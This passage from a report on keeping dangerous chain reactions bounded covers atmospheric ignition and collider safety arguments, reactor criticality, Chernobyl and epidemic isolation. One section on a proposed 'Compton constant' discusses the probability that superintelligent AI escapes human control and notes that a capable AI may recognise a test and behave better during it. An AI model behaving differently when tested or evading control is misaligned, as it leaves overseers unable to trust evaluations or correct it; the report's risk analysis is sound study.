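Dudley seems to have got his new calculation. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, another American weapons laboratory, published a paper in *Physical Review A* on the conditions under which a nuclear detonation could spread through an atmosphere or an ocean. They examined burning in which the hot matter is much hotter than the radiation around it, as in LA-602, and burning in which the two are at about the same temperature. This partly settled the question LA-602 had left open about other modes of burning. Weaver and Wood concluded that neither the Earth's atmosphere nor its oceans could sustain a spreading detonation under any circumstances.

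They also calculated what conditions would allow ignition. The most likely fuel was the deuterium in seawater, which accounts for about one hydrogen atom in 6,000. If it were twenty times as common, at one in 300, a bomb of 20 million megatons could ignite the ocean. That bomb would be 400,000 times as powerful as the largest one ever tested, and even it would not start a self-spreading reaction in the oceans as they are.

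## How far to trust a calculation that a catastrophe cannot start

Bethe's 1976 claim that a nuclear explosion could not possibly ignite the atmosphere relied on the laws of physics, a simplified model of burning air and a good deal of arithmetic. A mistake in any of these could have undermined his conclusion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) found in *Probing the Improbable* that when a calculated risk is very small, the chance that the calculation is wrong usually matters more than the result.

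### The chance that the argument is wrong

Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the safety argument is sound. A safety report gives P(X | A), the probability of the catastrophe if the argument is sound. People who have to decide whether to go ahead need the overall probability, P(X), which is

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Suppose a report estimates the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The argument looks solid, so a reader gives it one chance in a thousand of being flawed, and thinks that even then the catastrophe would have only one chance in a thousand of happening. The probability that the argument is sound and the catastrophe happens anyway is just under one in a billion, and the probability that the argument is flawed and the catastrophe happens is one in a million. Together they are about a thousand times the report's estimate, and nearly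 all of the risk comes from the possibility of a mistake. Refining the estimate to one in a trillion would hardly change the total. Even if the report concludes that the catastrophe is impossible, the one in a million risk from a flawed argument remains.

When a calculation puts the risk at one in a billion, doubt about the argument raises the estimate, because the true risk could be much higher but only negligibly lower. If the calculated risk were 30 per cent, a mistake could just as well mean that the true risk is lower.

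Many arguments may have more than a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that biomedical journals would retract between one paper in 1,000 and one in 100 if all of them received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Hospital staff give the wrong dose of a drug about 1 to 2 per cent of the time, even though lives depend on it. Physicists may well be more careful, but they would have to be many orders of magnitude more careful to justify trusting a calculated risk of one in a billion.

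The probability of disaster if the argument fails, P(X | not A), is harder to estimate. A flawed proof can still have a true conclusion, and most errors in safety reports would not make the world more dangerous. The estimate should depend on whether anyone can describe a plausible way for the catastrophe to happen. This helps answer the objection that the formula would forbid even dropping a pencil, since nobody can prove that doing so is safe. Ord and colleagues reply that no known mechanism connects dropping a pencil with the end of the world, so refusing to drop one seems just as likely to cause it.

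They also consider the possibility that their own argument is wrong. If there is a 90 per cent chance that readers should accept the report's figure of one in a billion, and a 10 per cent chance that they should use one in a million instead, the average is still about one in ten million.

### Castle Bravo

Ord and colleagues distinguish errors of theory, calculation and modelling. Lord Kelvin made an error of theory when he estimated from the Earth's heat that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old, because nobody yet knew about radioactivity, which supplies additional heat. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 to a calculation error, because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric ones. Their example of a modelling error is the American hydrogen bomb test Castle Bravo.

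The designers expected Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb they set off in the Marshall Islands on 1 March 1954, to release as much energy as 4 to 8 million tonnes of TNT, but it released the equivalent of 15 million. Its fuel contained two forms of lithium, and they were counting on the lighter one, lithium-6. When a neutron hits lithium-6, it produces tritium, a heavy form of hydrogen that fuses readily and releases a lot of energy. Fast neutrons also split the other form, lithium-7, into tritium and helium, and each split releases another neutron. The designers had treated lithium-7 as almost inert. Radioactive fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died.

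The designers of Castle Bravo understood nuclear reactions well and knew the stakes were high, but they still left out a reaction that mattered. Choosing pessimistic values for the reactions in a model does not protect against a reaction missing from it. The bomb's yield was two to four times the prediction, a larger factor than the smallest safety margin in LA-602. The two figures are not directly comparable, because LA-602 assumed the worst throughout, while the designers were trying to predict the most likely yield.

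### What cosmic rays can rule out

In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory was about to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together at nearly the speed of light. Some people feared that it might create a black hole. According to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), the physicist Frank Wilczek tried to reassure them, but mentioned in passing that the collider might produce strangelets. He thought a disaster of that kind was "not plausible", but his remark set off a new round of alarm in the press. Brookhaven then had four physicists, including Wilczek, review the dangers. They published their findings in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* (Jaffe, Busza and colleagues).

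A strangelet is a hypothetical lump of matter that contains strange quarks as well as the two kinds of quark in ordinary nuclei. If one had a negative charge and lasted long enough to come to rest, it would attract a nucleus, absorb part of it and become positively charged. It could then capture electrons until it was negative again, absorb another nucleus, and so on until it had consumed the Earth. Jaffe and colleagues could think of natural limits to this growth, such as that the strangelet might reach a stable positive form or the energy released might break it into pieces. But they did not understand strange matter well enough to rely on these limits, so to make the case for safety they had to show that the process would not start.

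The catastrophe could start only if strange matter were stable in bulk, small lumps of it (strangelets) lasted long enough, their preferred charge were negative, and the collider produced one. Jaffe and colleagues considered each condition unlikely. Strangelets are cold and dense, while the collisions are extremely hot, so producing one there has been compared to making an ice cube in a furnace. One model, extrapolated from earlier experiments, gave about one dangerous strangelet per 10⁴⁶ collisions. Jaffe and colleagues expected RHIC to produce 2 × 10¹¹ collisions in ten years.

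The cosmic-ray argument depends much less on theory than this reasoning does. Cosmic rays are fast particles and nuclei from space, and when they hit the Moon or one another, they repeat what happens in a collider. If N similar collisions have already happened without a disaster and an experiment adds n more, the risk from the experiment is unlikely to be much above n/N. If each collision has a probability q of causing a disaster, the chance that N of them pass safely is about e^(−qN), which falls below 5 per cent once qN is greater than 3. This argument works without knowing what strange matter is like, as long as nature's collisions were close enough to the collider's.

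For strangelets, it is hard to be sure of that. Iron nuclei with RHIC's energies have hit iron on the Moon's surface about 2 × 10²² times, which would make n/N about one in 100 billion. But the Moon is almost stationary relative to an incoming cosmic ray, so the products of the collision keep moving at high speed, and a strangelet might break up before it came to rest. A head-on collision between two beams can leave a strangelet almost motionless. *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?* (Dar, De Rujula and Heinz, 1999) avoids this problem by considering cosmic rays that collide with each other in space. Dangerous strangelets from these collisions would drift into newly forming stars and destroy them in explosions resembling supernovae, but astronomers see only a few supernovae per galaxy in a thousand years.

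That argument also has a gap. A strangelet that lasted slightly longer than a ten-millionth of a second would decay long before it reached a star, but could still come to rest in matter near the collider. *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* (Kent, 2000) examined such gaps in the observational evidence and stressed that they do not affect the theoretical arguments. Dar and colleagues conceded that strange matter is so poorly understood that someone could always invent a special assumption about strangelets to defeat their argument. Such assumptions make the observations less reassuring, but they don't make a dangerous strangelet more likely.

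### Vacuum decay

Empty space may not be in its lowest possible energy state. If it is not, a violent enough disturbance could tip a small region into a lower state, and the change would then spread outwards at the speed of light, destroying all ordinary matter in its path. Physicists call this vacuum decay, and it is the extreme case of a process that people can prevent but not stop. Light from the start of the decay would arrive at the same time as the decay, so nobody could be warned. No barrier would help, and a colony on another planet would survive only a little longer. In the formula from *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, g and e would both be 1.

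The cosmic-ray count works better for this danger than for strangelets, because the speed of the collision's products does not matter. Piet Hut and Martin Rees first made the argument in 1983. Jaffe and colleagues updated their count to about 10⁴⁷ collisions between iron nuclei, at RHIC energies or above, in the region from which an effect could have reached us by now. Dividing RHIC's 2 × 10¹¹ collisions by this number gives 2 × 10⁻³⁶. Gold is much rarer than iron in cosmic rays, and for gold the figure is 2 × 10⁻²⁶. Nobody had directly measured such heavy nuclei at these energies, so the reviewers had to extrapolate from lower ones, but even a very large error would leave these ratios tiny.

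The count also had a more serious flaw in its logic, which Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out in 2005. People could observe a long, undisturbed past even if vacuum decay were common, because nobody would be alive in the places it had reached. Human survival is therefore much weaker evidence than it seemed. Tegmark and Bostrom used the Earth's age instead. If such disasters happened often, most observers would live on planets that had formed early, before a disaster could reach them, but the Earth formed fairly late. From this they calculated that the risk from accelerators was below 10⁻¹² a year. This limit is still very low, but it is more than 14 orders of magnitude weaker than the one from the count for gold.

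Ord and colleagues note that RHIC had by then been running for five years on a flawed safety case, and they treat the episode as evidence that P(not A) is not negligible. The review also seems to contain an arithmetic error. To rule out black holes, Jaffe and colleagues calculated the ratio of the gravity in a collision to the gravity a black hole requires as 10⁻²². The mass and size they give lead to about 3 × 10⁻³³, so gravity is even weaker than they claimed. Neither mistake overturned the conclusion that RHIC was safe. This suggests that P(X | not A) can be much smaller than P(not A), although two examples are too few to estimate P(X | not A).

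### How small a risk is small enough?

Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, asked how small the risk would have to be before an experiment could go ahead. Dar and colleagues had shown that RHIC's chance of destroying the Earth within ten years was less than 2 × 10⁻⁸, and called this safe. Kent multiplied this bound by the world's population of six billion to get an upper limit of 120 expected deaths. No government would have approved the collider if it were certain to kill 120 people. The most cautious limit from the Brookhaven review, 10⁻⁵, corresponds to 60,000 expected deaths.

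These are upper limits, and Kent thought the true risk was probably zero. But he argued that the limits alone could not justify the reassurance people drew from them. In their first version, the Brookhaven reviewers said that a limit of about one in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent complained, they removed this claim and said that theory was enough to show that the collider was safe. Kent found that argument defensible, but the laboratory had given the public a different one.

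In a note added in 2015, he explained why the Moon's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. The reviewers set their limit at the level of risk where cosmic rays would, on average, have produced one dangerous strangelet on the Moon by now. At that level, the Moon would still have had a 37 per cent chance (e⁻¹) of surviving, so its survival is hardly evidence against a risk of that size.

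Kent derived an acceptable risk from existing policy. British guidance on radioactive waste capped the risk of killing about five people at one in a million per year. Lowering that cap in proportion to the number of people at risk gives about 10⁻¹⁵ a year for killing everyone alive, or 10⁻²² if future generations count. Some physicists preferred to compare the experiment's risk with that of a giant asteroid strike, roughly 10⁻⁹ a year. Kent replied that an unavoidable danger does not justify adding an avoidable one. Reasonable people will disagree about the right limit, but whatever it is, Kent advised settling it before the experiment, with people who have no stake in the experiment.

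### Black holes at the Large Hadron Collider

The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva collides protons at much higher energies than RHIC. Some theories with extra dimensions of space predicted that it could make microscopic black holes. In *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, Giddings and Mangano (2008) made a series of safety arguments, each assuming that the previous one had failed.

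Physicists expect such a black hole to evaporate in about 10⁻²⁷ seconds. If it did not, it would probably carry an electric charge, as would the black holes that cosmic rays have been making for billions of years. Charged black holes lose energy quickly in matter, so many of those made by cosmic rays should have stopped inside the Earth or the Sun, and both still exist. But a black hole might somehow lose its charge without evaporating, although no known theory allows this. Neutral black holes made by cosmic rays would fly straight through the Earth and the Sun, while some of those made at the LHC might be slow enough for the Earth's gravity to hold them.

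Giddings and Mangano then asked how fast a trapped black hole would grow. The rate depends on the distance below which the extra dimensions make gravity stronger. If that distance is less than about 20 nanometres, a black hole would take longer than the solar system's natural lifetime to become dangerous. If it is greater, growth could be faster, but black holes made by cosmic rays would then also have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop even neutral ones. Astronomers have found such stars that are at least a billion years old, which rules out any distance above about 1.5 nanometres. The two ranges overlap, so together they cover every distance, even though the calculation assumes the fastest possible growth in the Earth and the slowest possible growth in the stars. Even if the process started where the distance is short, it would be too slow to matter.

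Layers like these are the best answer to the problem of model error. If two independent arguments each have a one in a thousand chance of being wrong, the chance that both are wrong is only one in a million. Kent warned, however, that arguments from theory and from observation are rarely fully independent, because a surprise in physics might upset both. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Mangano spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk in Oxford. The formula shows why nobody should treat such a number as the actual risk, because doing so would require near-perfect certainty that the argument has no dangerous flaw.

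Ord and colleagues admired the layered case but were not fully satisfied. They calculated that even if an argument had only one chance in 10,000 of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15 per cent to keep the expected number of deaths below 1,000. They thought nobody had justified a figure that low. This standard may be too strict, because a flaw would lead to disaster only if the danger were real despite several lines of evidence against it. Either way, a more powerful collider needs a new analysis, and *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production* (Sokolov and Pshirkov, 2016) provides one for a proposed machine with about seven times the LHC's energy.

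### A Compton constant for AI

Tegmark and three students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology later proposed the Compton constant in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025). It is the probability that a superintelligent AI system, one more capable than people in every respect, would escape human control. They named it after Compton's supposed estimate of the risk of igniting the atmosphere. In an interview reproduced in News Sniffer's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence*, Tegmark said that the companies building such systems should calculate it. PC Gamer reported that he hoped a figure agreed by several companies would create political pressure for safety measures.

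Current estimates range from negligible to 90 per cent. Engels and colleagues report that Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, considers the probability negligible, that Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has put it at 10 to 20 per cent, and that Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer, has considered it high enough to make loss of control the default. PC Gamer gives Tegmark's own figure as 90 per cent. They may not all have meant the same event, which is one reason to define it properly.

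The constant covers a single occasion on which people try to keep control. If such occasions recur at intervals of τ and one failure is permanent, the probability of still being in control after a time t is

P(t) = (1 − p)^(t/τ),

where p is the Compton constant. If p is 1 per cent and the occasions come once a year, the chance of remaining in control falls to half after 69 years. If p is 10 per cent, this takes less than seven years. The formula assumes that each occasion is independent of the others. But p might be 10 per cent because nobody knows whether a method works at all. In that case, it would either fail on the first occasion or go on working, and the chance of remaining in control would stay at 90 per cent.

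AI research has no equivalent of the physics behind these calculations. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller could set an upper limit on how readily nitrogen fuses. There is no accepted equation for what a superintelligent system would do, and no similar worst case to put into one. AI also lacks a record like that of cosmic rays, which are reassuring because they have already caused more collisions than any experiment, many of them at higher energies. Developers can test only the systems they have, so they must extrapolate to the more powerful ones they are worried about. Nuclei also behave the same way whether or not anyone is measuring them, but a capable AI system may recognise a test and behave better during it.

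*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies to part of this objection with the example of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart after launch in 1986. The engineers who had warned against the launch had no large statistical trials to rely on either. Risk managers often have to use rough and disputed expert judgement, because postponing a decision also has consequences. This is a good reason to make an estimate, but it does not make the estimate precise.

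The model-error formula shows that a low calculated figure would mean little. Suppose a company calculates a Compton constant of one in 1,000. Independent experts put the chance that its argument is flawed at 50 per cent, and the chance of losing control if it is flawed at 10 per cent. The overall probability is about 5 per cent, and almost all of it comes from the experts' judgement, which the calculation was supposed to improve on. A high figure would be easier to support. A company could show that the risk is substantial by finding one realistic way in which its controls repeatedly fail, but it could show that the risk is tiny only by ruling out every way that matters, including those nobody has thought of.

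## How a nuclear reactor keeps a chain reaction bounded

Physicists could bring uranium a little closer to a self-sustaining chain reaction each day, a gradual test that was impossible for the ignition of the atmosphere. They needed to work this way because they wanted a reaction that they could start, let grow and then stop. A reactor is the best-understood case of a process that people deliberately take above its threshold and still keep within limits.

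### The approach to k = 1 in Chicago Pile-1

In the autumn of 1942, a team led by Enrico Fermi built the first nuclear reactor, Chicago Pile-1, in a squash court under the stands of a University of Chicago stadium. They stacked about 350 tonnes of graphite and 42 tonnes of uranium and uranium oxide. Each uranium nucleus that splits releases two or three neutrons, and the graphite slows them, which makes them more likely to split another nucleus. A larger pile loses a smaller share of its neutrons through its surface, so each layer the team added raised k, the average number of neutrons from each split nucleus that go on to split another.

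They could follow this rise without reaching the threshold. A few uranium nuclei split spontaneously, giving the pile a steady trickle of neutrons that start chains. While k is below 1, the total number of neutrons is roughly proportional to 1/(1 − k). As k approaches 1, this number grows without limit, so its reciprocal falls towards zero.

*Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction* (Fermi, 1952) describes how the team estimated when the pile would reach the threshold. Every night they left a piece of indium foil near the centre of the pile, and in the morning they measured how radioactive the neutrons had made it. They divided the square of the pile's effective radius by this reading, to allow for the pile's growing size. The result fell from 390 at the 15th layer to 149 at the 36th, 25 at the 51st and 9.5 at the 54th. A straight line through the last two points reaches zero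 just before the 56th layer, where Fermi placed the threshold. Similar lines through earlier readings from the second half of the construction reach zero a few layers too soon, so anyone relying on them would have become cautious early.

The nightly readings also guarded against an error in the team's estimates. The team had tested its materials in about thirty smaller piles, and when the real pile became critical, it found that these tests had understated k by about 0.003 or 0.004. An increase in k of about twice that size can turn a reactor that a person can control by hand into one that nobody can control.

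Well before the 56th layer, the team inserted strips of cadmium, which absorbs neutrons. Any one of the strips could keep k below 1. On 2 December, with the 57th layer in place, they removed all but one strip, and the physicist George Weil pulled out the last in stages. The U.S. Department of Energy's *The First Reactor* (1982) recounts that after each stage the neutron count rose and then levelled off where Fermi had predicted. In mid-afternoon Fermi asked Weil to pull the strip out another foot and said that this time the count would keep climbing. With all the cadmium out, k was about 1.0006, and the power doubled roughly every minute. A tiny change in k made the difference between levelling off and doubling, and writers on AI have since used the pile as an analogy for AI systems that improve themselves.

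The pile ran for 28 minutes and reached about half a watt. According to Fermi's report, the automatic safety rods ended the run, but in the Energy Department's history, Fermi ordered a rod inserted.

The team had prepared several ways of stopping the reaction. Magnets held two safety rods outside the pile. If the neutron count rose above a set limit, the magnets released the rods and weights pulled them in within about two seconds. A break anywhere in the safety circuit would also have released the rods and shut the pile down. This system interrupted the experiment that morning because someone had set the limit too low. Another weighted rod hung from a rope, which Norman Hilberry stood ready to cut with an axe. Three more men waited on a platform above the pile, ready to flood it with a cadmium solution if the rods failed.

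The pile had no radiation shield and no cooling. OSTI, the Energy Department's archive of technical reports, quotes official historians who called the test a "gamble" in one of the most densely populated parts of the country. But when someone asked Fermi what he would do if anything went wrong, he replied, "I will walk away – leisurely," according to the Nuclear Museum.

### Delayed neutrons and prompt criticality

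Fermi could work slowly because a small group of neutrons arrive late. Most neutrons in a reactor cause the next fission within about a thousandth of a second, and in many designs much sooner. Without the late neutrons, a reaction with k at 1.001 and a generation time of a ten-thousandth of a second would go through 10,000 generations in a second, and 1.001^10,000 is about 22,000. If a safety rod took two seconds to fall, the power would in theory grow nearly 500 million-fold in that time.

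Real reactors are slower because some of the neutrons do not come directly from fission. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Prompt and Delayed Neutrons Summary* (1993), prompt neutrons appear within 10⁻¹³ seconds of a fission. Another 0.65 per cent of the neutrons from uranium-235 appear later, when certain fragments of the split nuclei decay. The department's *Reactor Theory (Neutron Characteristics)* (1993) puts their average delay at 12.5 seconds. The average generation time over all neutrons is therefore

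0.9935 × 0.0001 + 0.0065 × 12.5 ≈ 0.08 seconds.

That leaves about twelve generations a second, so the number of neutrons grows by a factor of 1.001^12, or 1.012, each second. The delayed neutrons, fewer than one in a hundred, slow the growth from 22,000-fold a second to roughly one per cent a second.

This average is useful only while k is very close to 1. At a k of 1.001, prompt neutrons alone multiply by 1.001 × 0.9935, or about 0.9945, in each generation. Chains of prompt neutrons therefore die out, and the reaction continues only as delayed neutrons appear and start new ones. Once k reaches 1/0.9935, or about 1.0065, prompt neutrons alone can sustain the reaction without that delay, and engineers call the reactor prompt critical.

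The table shows how abruptly this happens. Its figures use the same prompt generation time as before but treat prompt and delayed neutrons separately, so the figure at 1.001 is slightly higher than the simple average gives.

| k | Growth in power in one second |
|---|---|
| 1.001 | about 1.5 per cent |
| 1.003 | about 7 per cent |
| 1.005 | about 30 per cent |
| 1.0075 | more than 20,000-fold |

With k at 1.0006, Chicago Pile-1 was less than a tenth of the way to prompt criticality. When one of its control strips was a centimetre from the position at which k equalled 1, the power took about four hours to change by a factor of 2.7. Operators kept the power steady by moving a rod a centimetre or two now and then, mostly to compensate for changes in air pressure. The team had built an automatic regulator but hardly used it, because manual control was so easy.

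The margin depends on the fuel. Only 0.21 per cent of the neutrons from plutonium-239 are delayed, so plutonium becomes prompt critical at a k of about 1.0021, a margin less than a third of that for uranium-235. Reactors that run on uranium also produce plutonium and burn some of it, so their margin shrinks as the fuel ages.

### The Slotin accident

Louis Slotin, who helped write the account of the pile's controls in Fermi's report, later worked at Los Alamos. On 21 May 1946 he was showing colleagues how to bring a plutonium bomb core close to criticality by lowering a hollow beryllium half-sphere over it. The beryllium reflected escaping neutrons back into the core, so k rose as the half-sphere came closer. Slotin kept the gap open with a screwdriver blade, without the spacers that would have stopped the half-sphere from closing.

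The screwdriver slipped, the beryllium dropped, and the core became prompt critical. People in the room saw a blue flash and felt heat. In solid plutonium a generation of neutrons lasts about ten nanoseconds, so the burst was over long before Slotin could react. It ended because the core heated and expanded, which brought k back down. Slotin then threw the beryllium off, which kept the reaction from restarting.

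Slotin died of radiation sickness nine days later. The seven other people in the room survived the immediate effects. Los Alamos later estimated that about 3 × 10¹⁵ nuclei had split. At 200 million electronvolts each, they released about 96,000 joules, roughly enough to boil a mug of water. A natural limit had held the reaction to a tiny fraction of a bomb's energy, but that limit was much too high to keep Slotin's radiation dose survivable.

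Like Fermi, Slotin approached the threshold gradually while instruments counted neutrons. The counter showed how close he was, but it could not keep the beryllium from falling, and with his core one slip could carry k from just below 1 to above 1.0021.

### Negative and positive feedback

Heat lowered k in Slotin's core. Engineers call this negative feedback, and they try to build it into reactors so that a rise in power corrects itself. If each degree of warming lowered k by 0.00002, a reactor with a k of 1.001 would return to a k of 1 after warming by 50 degrees.

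The fastest feedback of this kind usually comes from the fuel. Most of its uranium is uranium-238, which absorbs more neutrons as it gets hotter. Fission heats the fuel directly, so this effect starts almost at once. The cooling water acts more slowly, and its effect depends on the design. In most modern power reactors the water also slows the neutrons down, as the graphite did in Chicago. If the water boils, steam bubbles replace some of it, so fewer neutrons slow down enough to split uranium, and k falls.

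The Soviet RBMK reactor used graphite to slow its neutrons and water to cool the fuel. The reaction did not need the water, which mainly absorbed neutrons that might otherwise have split uranium. When water turned to steam, k could therefore rise, producing more power and still more steam. Engineers call steam bubbles voids, and the void coefficient is the change in k for a given increase in steam. A positive void coefficient can turn a small disturbance into a self-sustaining rise in power, unless some other feedback is stronger.

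According to *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), a report by advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, losing all the cooling water would raise k by four to five times the delayed-neutron fraction once the fuel had been in use for a while. An increase equal to that fraction is enough to take a reactor from critical to prompt critical. The design documents gave the void coefficient as negative, which was true with fresh fuel. It became positive as the fuel burned up, and more so when operators withdrew most of the control rods.

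### How the shutdown rods made Chernobyl worse

On 26 April 1986, the staff of the fourth reactor at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine were testing one of its turbines. They had planned to run the test at 700 megawatts of heat output, but the power had fallen to 30, and they could raise it only to about 200. Xenon, a fission product that absorbs neutrons strongly, had built up in the core and was holding k down, so the staff pulled out control rods to compensate. The World Nuclear Association's *Sequence of Events* reports that the core was left with the absorption of about eight rods, when the rules required at least fifteen.

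The operators probably did not know this. The computer that calculated the figure was about 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes. They also thought the rule was meant to help them keep the power even across a large core, and nobody had told them that breaking it made the void coefficient much worse.

At 1:23:40 in the morning an operator pressed the emergency shutdown button. A length of graphite hung below each absorbing rod to keep water out of the channel when the rod was withdrawn. When a rod was fully out, its graphite sat in the middle of the core with 1.25 metres of water beneath it. As the rod came down, the graphite pushed this water out of the bottom of the core before the absorber could have much effect there. Water absorbs more neutrons than graphite, so k rose in the lower part of the core. The chain reactions in the upper and lower halves were running almost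 independently, so the lower half could surge by itself. Full insertion took 18 seconds, compared with about two for the safety rods in Chicago.

Three seconds after the button was pressed, alarms indicated that the power was rising fast, according to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International. Explosions then destroyed the reactor. A prompt-critical rise in power caused them, according to course notes from nuceng.ca (2004).

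Investigators still disagree about what started the surge. The IAEA's advisers thought it likely that the cooling pumps had slowed during the test, letting more steam form, and called the rods "probably a decisive contributory factor". Anatoly Dyatlov, the engineer who supervised the test, rejected the explanation about the pumps, arguing in Nuclear Engineering International that the flow of water had fallen by only 10 per cent over 36 seconds and that the automatic regulator had coped with it. He believed the shutdown itself caused the accident. Dyatlov had an obvious interest in blaming the design, but the timing of the alarms is consistent with both his account and a power rise that the rods only accelerated. On either account, the reactor was in a state where an emergency shutdown was dangerous.

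Staff at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania had already found the fault in 1983. The chief designer told the other plants and promised changes, but he did not make them. Apparently many people believed that the conditions in which the fault mattered would never arise. Soviet officials did not mention it when they presented the accident in Vienna in August 1986, and they blamed the operators for almost everything. The IAEA's advisers largely accepted this account at first, but in 1992 they shifted much of the responsibility to the design.

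A response can thus raise k when people most need it to lower k. Testing the rods in normal operation would not have revealed this, because enough of them were normally already partly inserted. A shutdown system has to work from the worst state the process can reach, even if the rules forbid that state.

### Stopping the reaction, cooling the fuel and keeping the radioactivity in

Shutting down a reactor ends the chain reaction, but the fuel continues to produce heat. The fragments of split nuclei are radioactive, and their decay initially releases heat at about 6 or 7 per cent of the reactor's full power. This decay heat drops to about 1 per cent after an hour and half a per cent after a day. One decay does not cause another, so the process has no multiplication factor and control rods cannot affect it. Operators can only keep cooling the fuel until the heat has faded.

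When an earthquake struck Japan on 11 March 2011, control rods went in automatically at the three running reactors at Fukushima and stopped the chain reactions. Nearly an hour later, a tsunami flooded the backup generators that powered the cooling systems. Each of the two larger reactors normally produced about 2,400 megawatts of heat, and a day after the shutdown its fuel was still giving off about 12 megawatts, enough to boil away some 17 tonnes of cold water an hour. Without adequate cooling, the fuel melted in all three reactors. The fuel's hot metal casing also reacted with steam to produce hydrogen, which exploded in several of the buildings. Radioactive material escaped, and more than 100,000 people had to leave their homes.

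Holding the radioactive material in is another separate task. In nuclear engineering, "containment" usually means the structure built to do this, a narrower meaning than elsewhere in this report. At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, operators lost control of the cooling and about half the core melted, but the containment building kept nearly all the radioactive material inside. Chernobyl had no such building. The space around its core could withstand the steam from only two burst fuel channels. When more burst, the pressure lifted the 2,000-tonne cover and tore apart the remaining channels. IChemE, the professional body for chemical engineers, records that workers spent the next six months building a concrete "sarcophagus" over the ruins to limit the release. The Los Angeles Times' *Chernobyl Design Flaws Made Accident Worse, Soviet Report Concedes* reported 31 deaths and 135,000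 people evacuated by August 1986.

Calling a reactor accident "contained" could therefore mean that the chain reaction ended, that the fuel stayed cool, or that no radioactive material escaped. Chicago Pile-1 posed only the problem of stopping the reaction. It had run for less than half an hour at half a watt, so it had almost no decay heat and very little radioactive waste.

### The conditions that make control possible

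Reactor operators benefit from knowing that the threshold is k = 1 and that delayed neutrons stop protecting them at a k of about 1.0065. Physicists can also measure how much each layer of fuel or each rod changes k. Fermi's team had a warning before the threshold, because the neutron count climbs steeply as k approaches 1 from below. Measurements like these help only if they cover what matters and people see them in time. At Chernobyl, the reading the operators needed most was out of date and in another room, although they had thousands of others.

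The third condition is having time to act. Delayed neutrons provide that time, and it is lucky that uranium fission naturally produces them. If all the neutrons had been prompt, Weil could not have controlled the pile by hand.

Self-correcting design can sometimes stop a power surge that is too fast for people to control. Operators of TRIGA reactors, which are used for research and training, deliberately take them past prompt criticality for a moment. The power rises sharply and heats the fuel, which lowers k enough to end the burst within a fraction of a second. The fuel is designed to survive this, and the operators stand behind thick shielding. In the RBMK, by contrast, feedback could amplify a rise in power, and the design relied on staff to intervene quickly. The IAEA's advisers called this an "unacceptable conflict" with the principle that safety systems should act automatically as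 soon as a plant is in serious danger.

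## Diseases, engineered organisms and tiny machines that copy themselves

Reactor operators can control a chain reaction because they get a warning and have time to act on it. In an epidemic, the warning is usually a symptom, such as a fever or a rash. Whether that warning comes early enough depends on how many people a patient infects before the symptom appears.

### Symptoms as a warning

Fraser, Riley and colleagues (2004), in *Factors that make an infectious disease outbreak controllable*, asked when health workers can end an outbreak without a vaccine or treatment, by isolating people with symptoms and tracing their contacts. They found that it depends on the basic reproduction number, R0, and on θ (theta), the share of transmission that happens before symptoms appear or comes from people who never develop any.

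An average case infects θ × R0 people without warning and (1 − θ) × R0 people after falling ill. If isolation prevents a fraction ε of the later infections, the reproduction number becomes

R = R0 × (1 − ε + εθ).

If isolation is perfect, ε is 1 and R = R0 × θ, so the outbreak dies out if θ is below 1/R0. This means that even perfect isolation works only if infected people infect, on average, fewer than one other person before they have symptoms.

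The table applies this condition to the four diseases that Fraser and colleagues examined.

| Disease | θ | Perfect isolation works if R0 is below | Estimated R0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SARS | under 11% | 9 | 2 to 4 |
| Smallpox | up to 20% | 5 | 4 to 10 |
| Pandemic influenza | 30 to 50% | 2 to 3.3 | under 21 |
| HIV | 80 to 100% | 1 to 1.25 | above 1, up to about 5 |

SARS is well inside the limit. Even at the most pessimistic values, an R0 of 4 and a θ of 11 per cent, each patient infects an average of 0.44 people before falling ill. Isolation does not have to be perfect, because preventing about 84 per cent of the later infections would bring R below 1. Smallpox is harder to control by isolation alone, but Fraser and colleagues predicted that isolation and effective contact tracing together would stop it.

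The influenza estimate is much less certain. The upper limit of 21 comes from a 1978 outbreak in a boys' boarding school, which is not typical of a whole country. If R0 is 2 and θ is 40 per cent, perfect isolation reduces R to 0.8, but isolation that prevents only three quarters of the later infections leaves it at 1.1. Fraser and colleagues also doubted that anyone could trace contacts fast enough, because influenza symptoms take only about two days to appear and people are infectious for three or four. Someone who feels ill at work and stays until the evening has already spent a good part of that infectious period without being isolated.

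The generation time does not appear in the condition because the calculation assumes that people go into isolation as soon as they have symptoms. In practice there are delays, and infections during those delays count towards θ. A day's delay matters more for a fast disease than for a slow one. But even a slow disease can be hard to contain if it spreads before symptoms appear. HIV can take years to cause AIDS, and by then the patient may have caused most of the infections they will ever cause. Fraser and colleagues concluded that isolating AIDS patients and tracing their contacts would have done little to stop the early spread of HIV.

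### SARS in 2003 and COVID-19 in 2020

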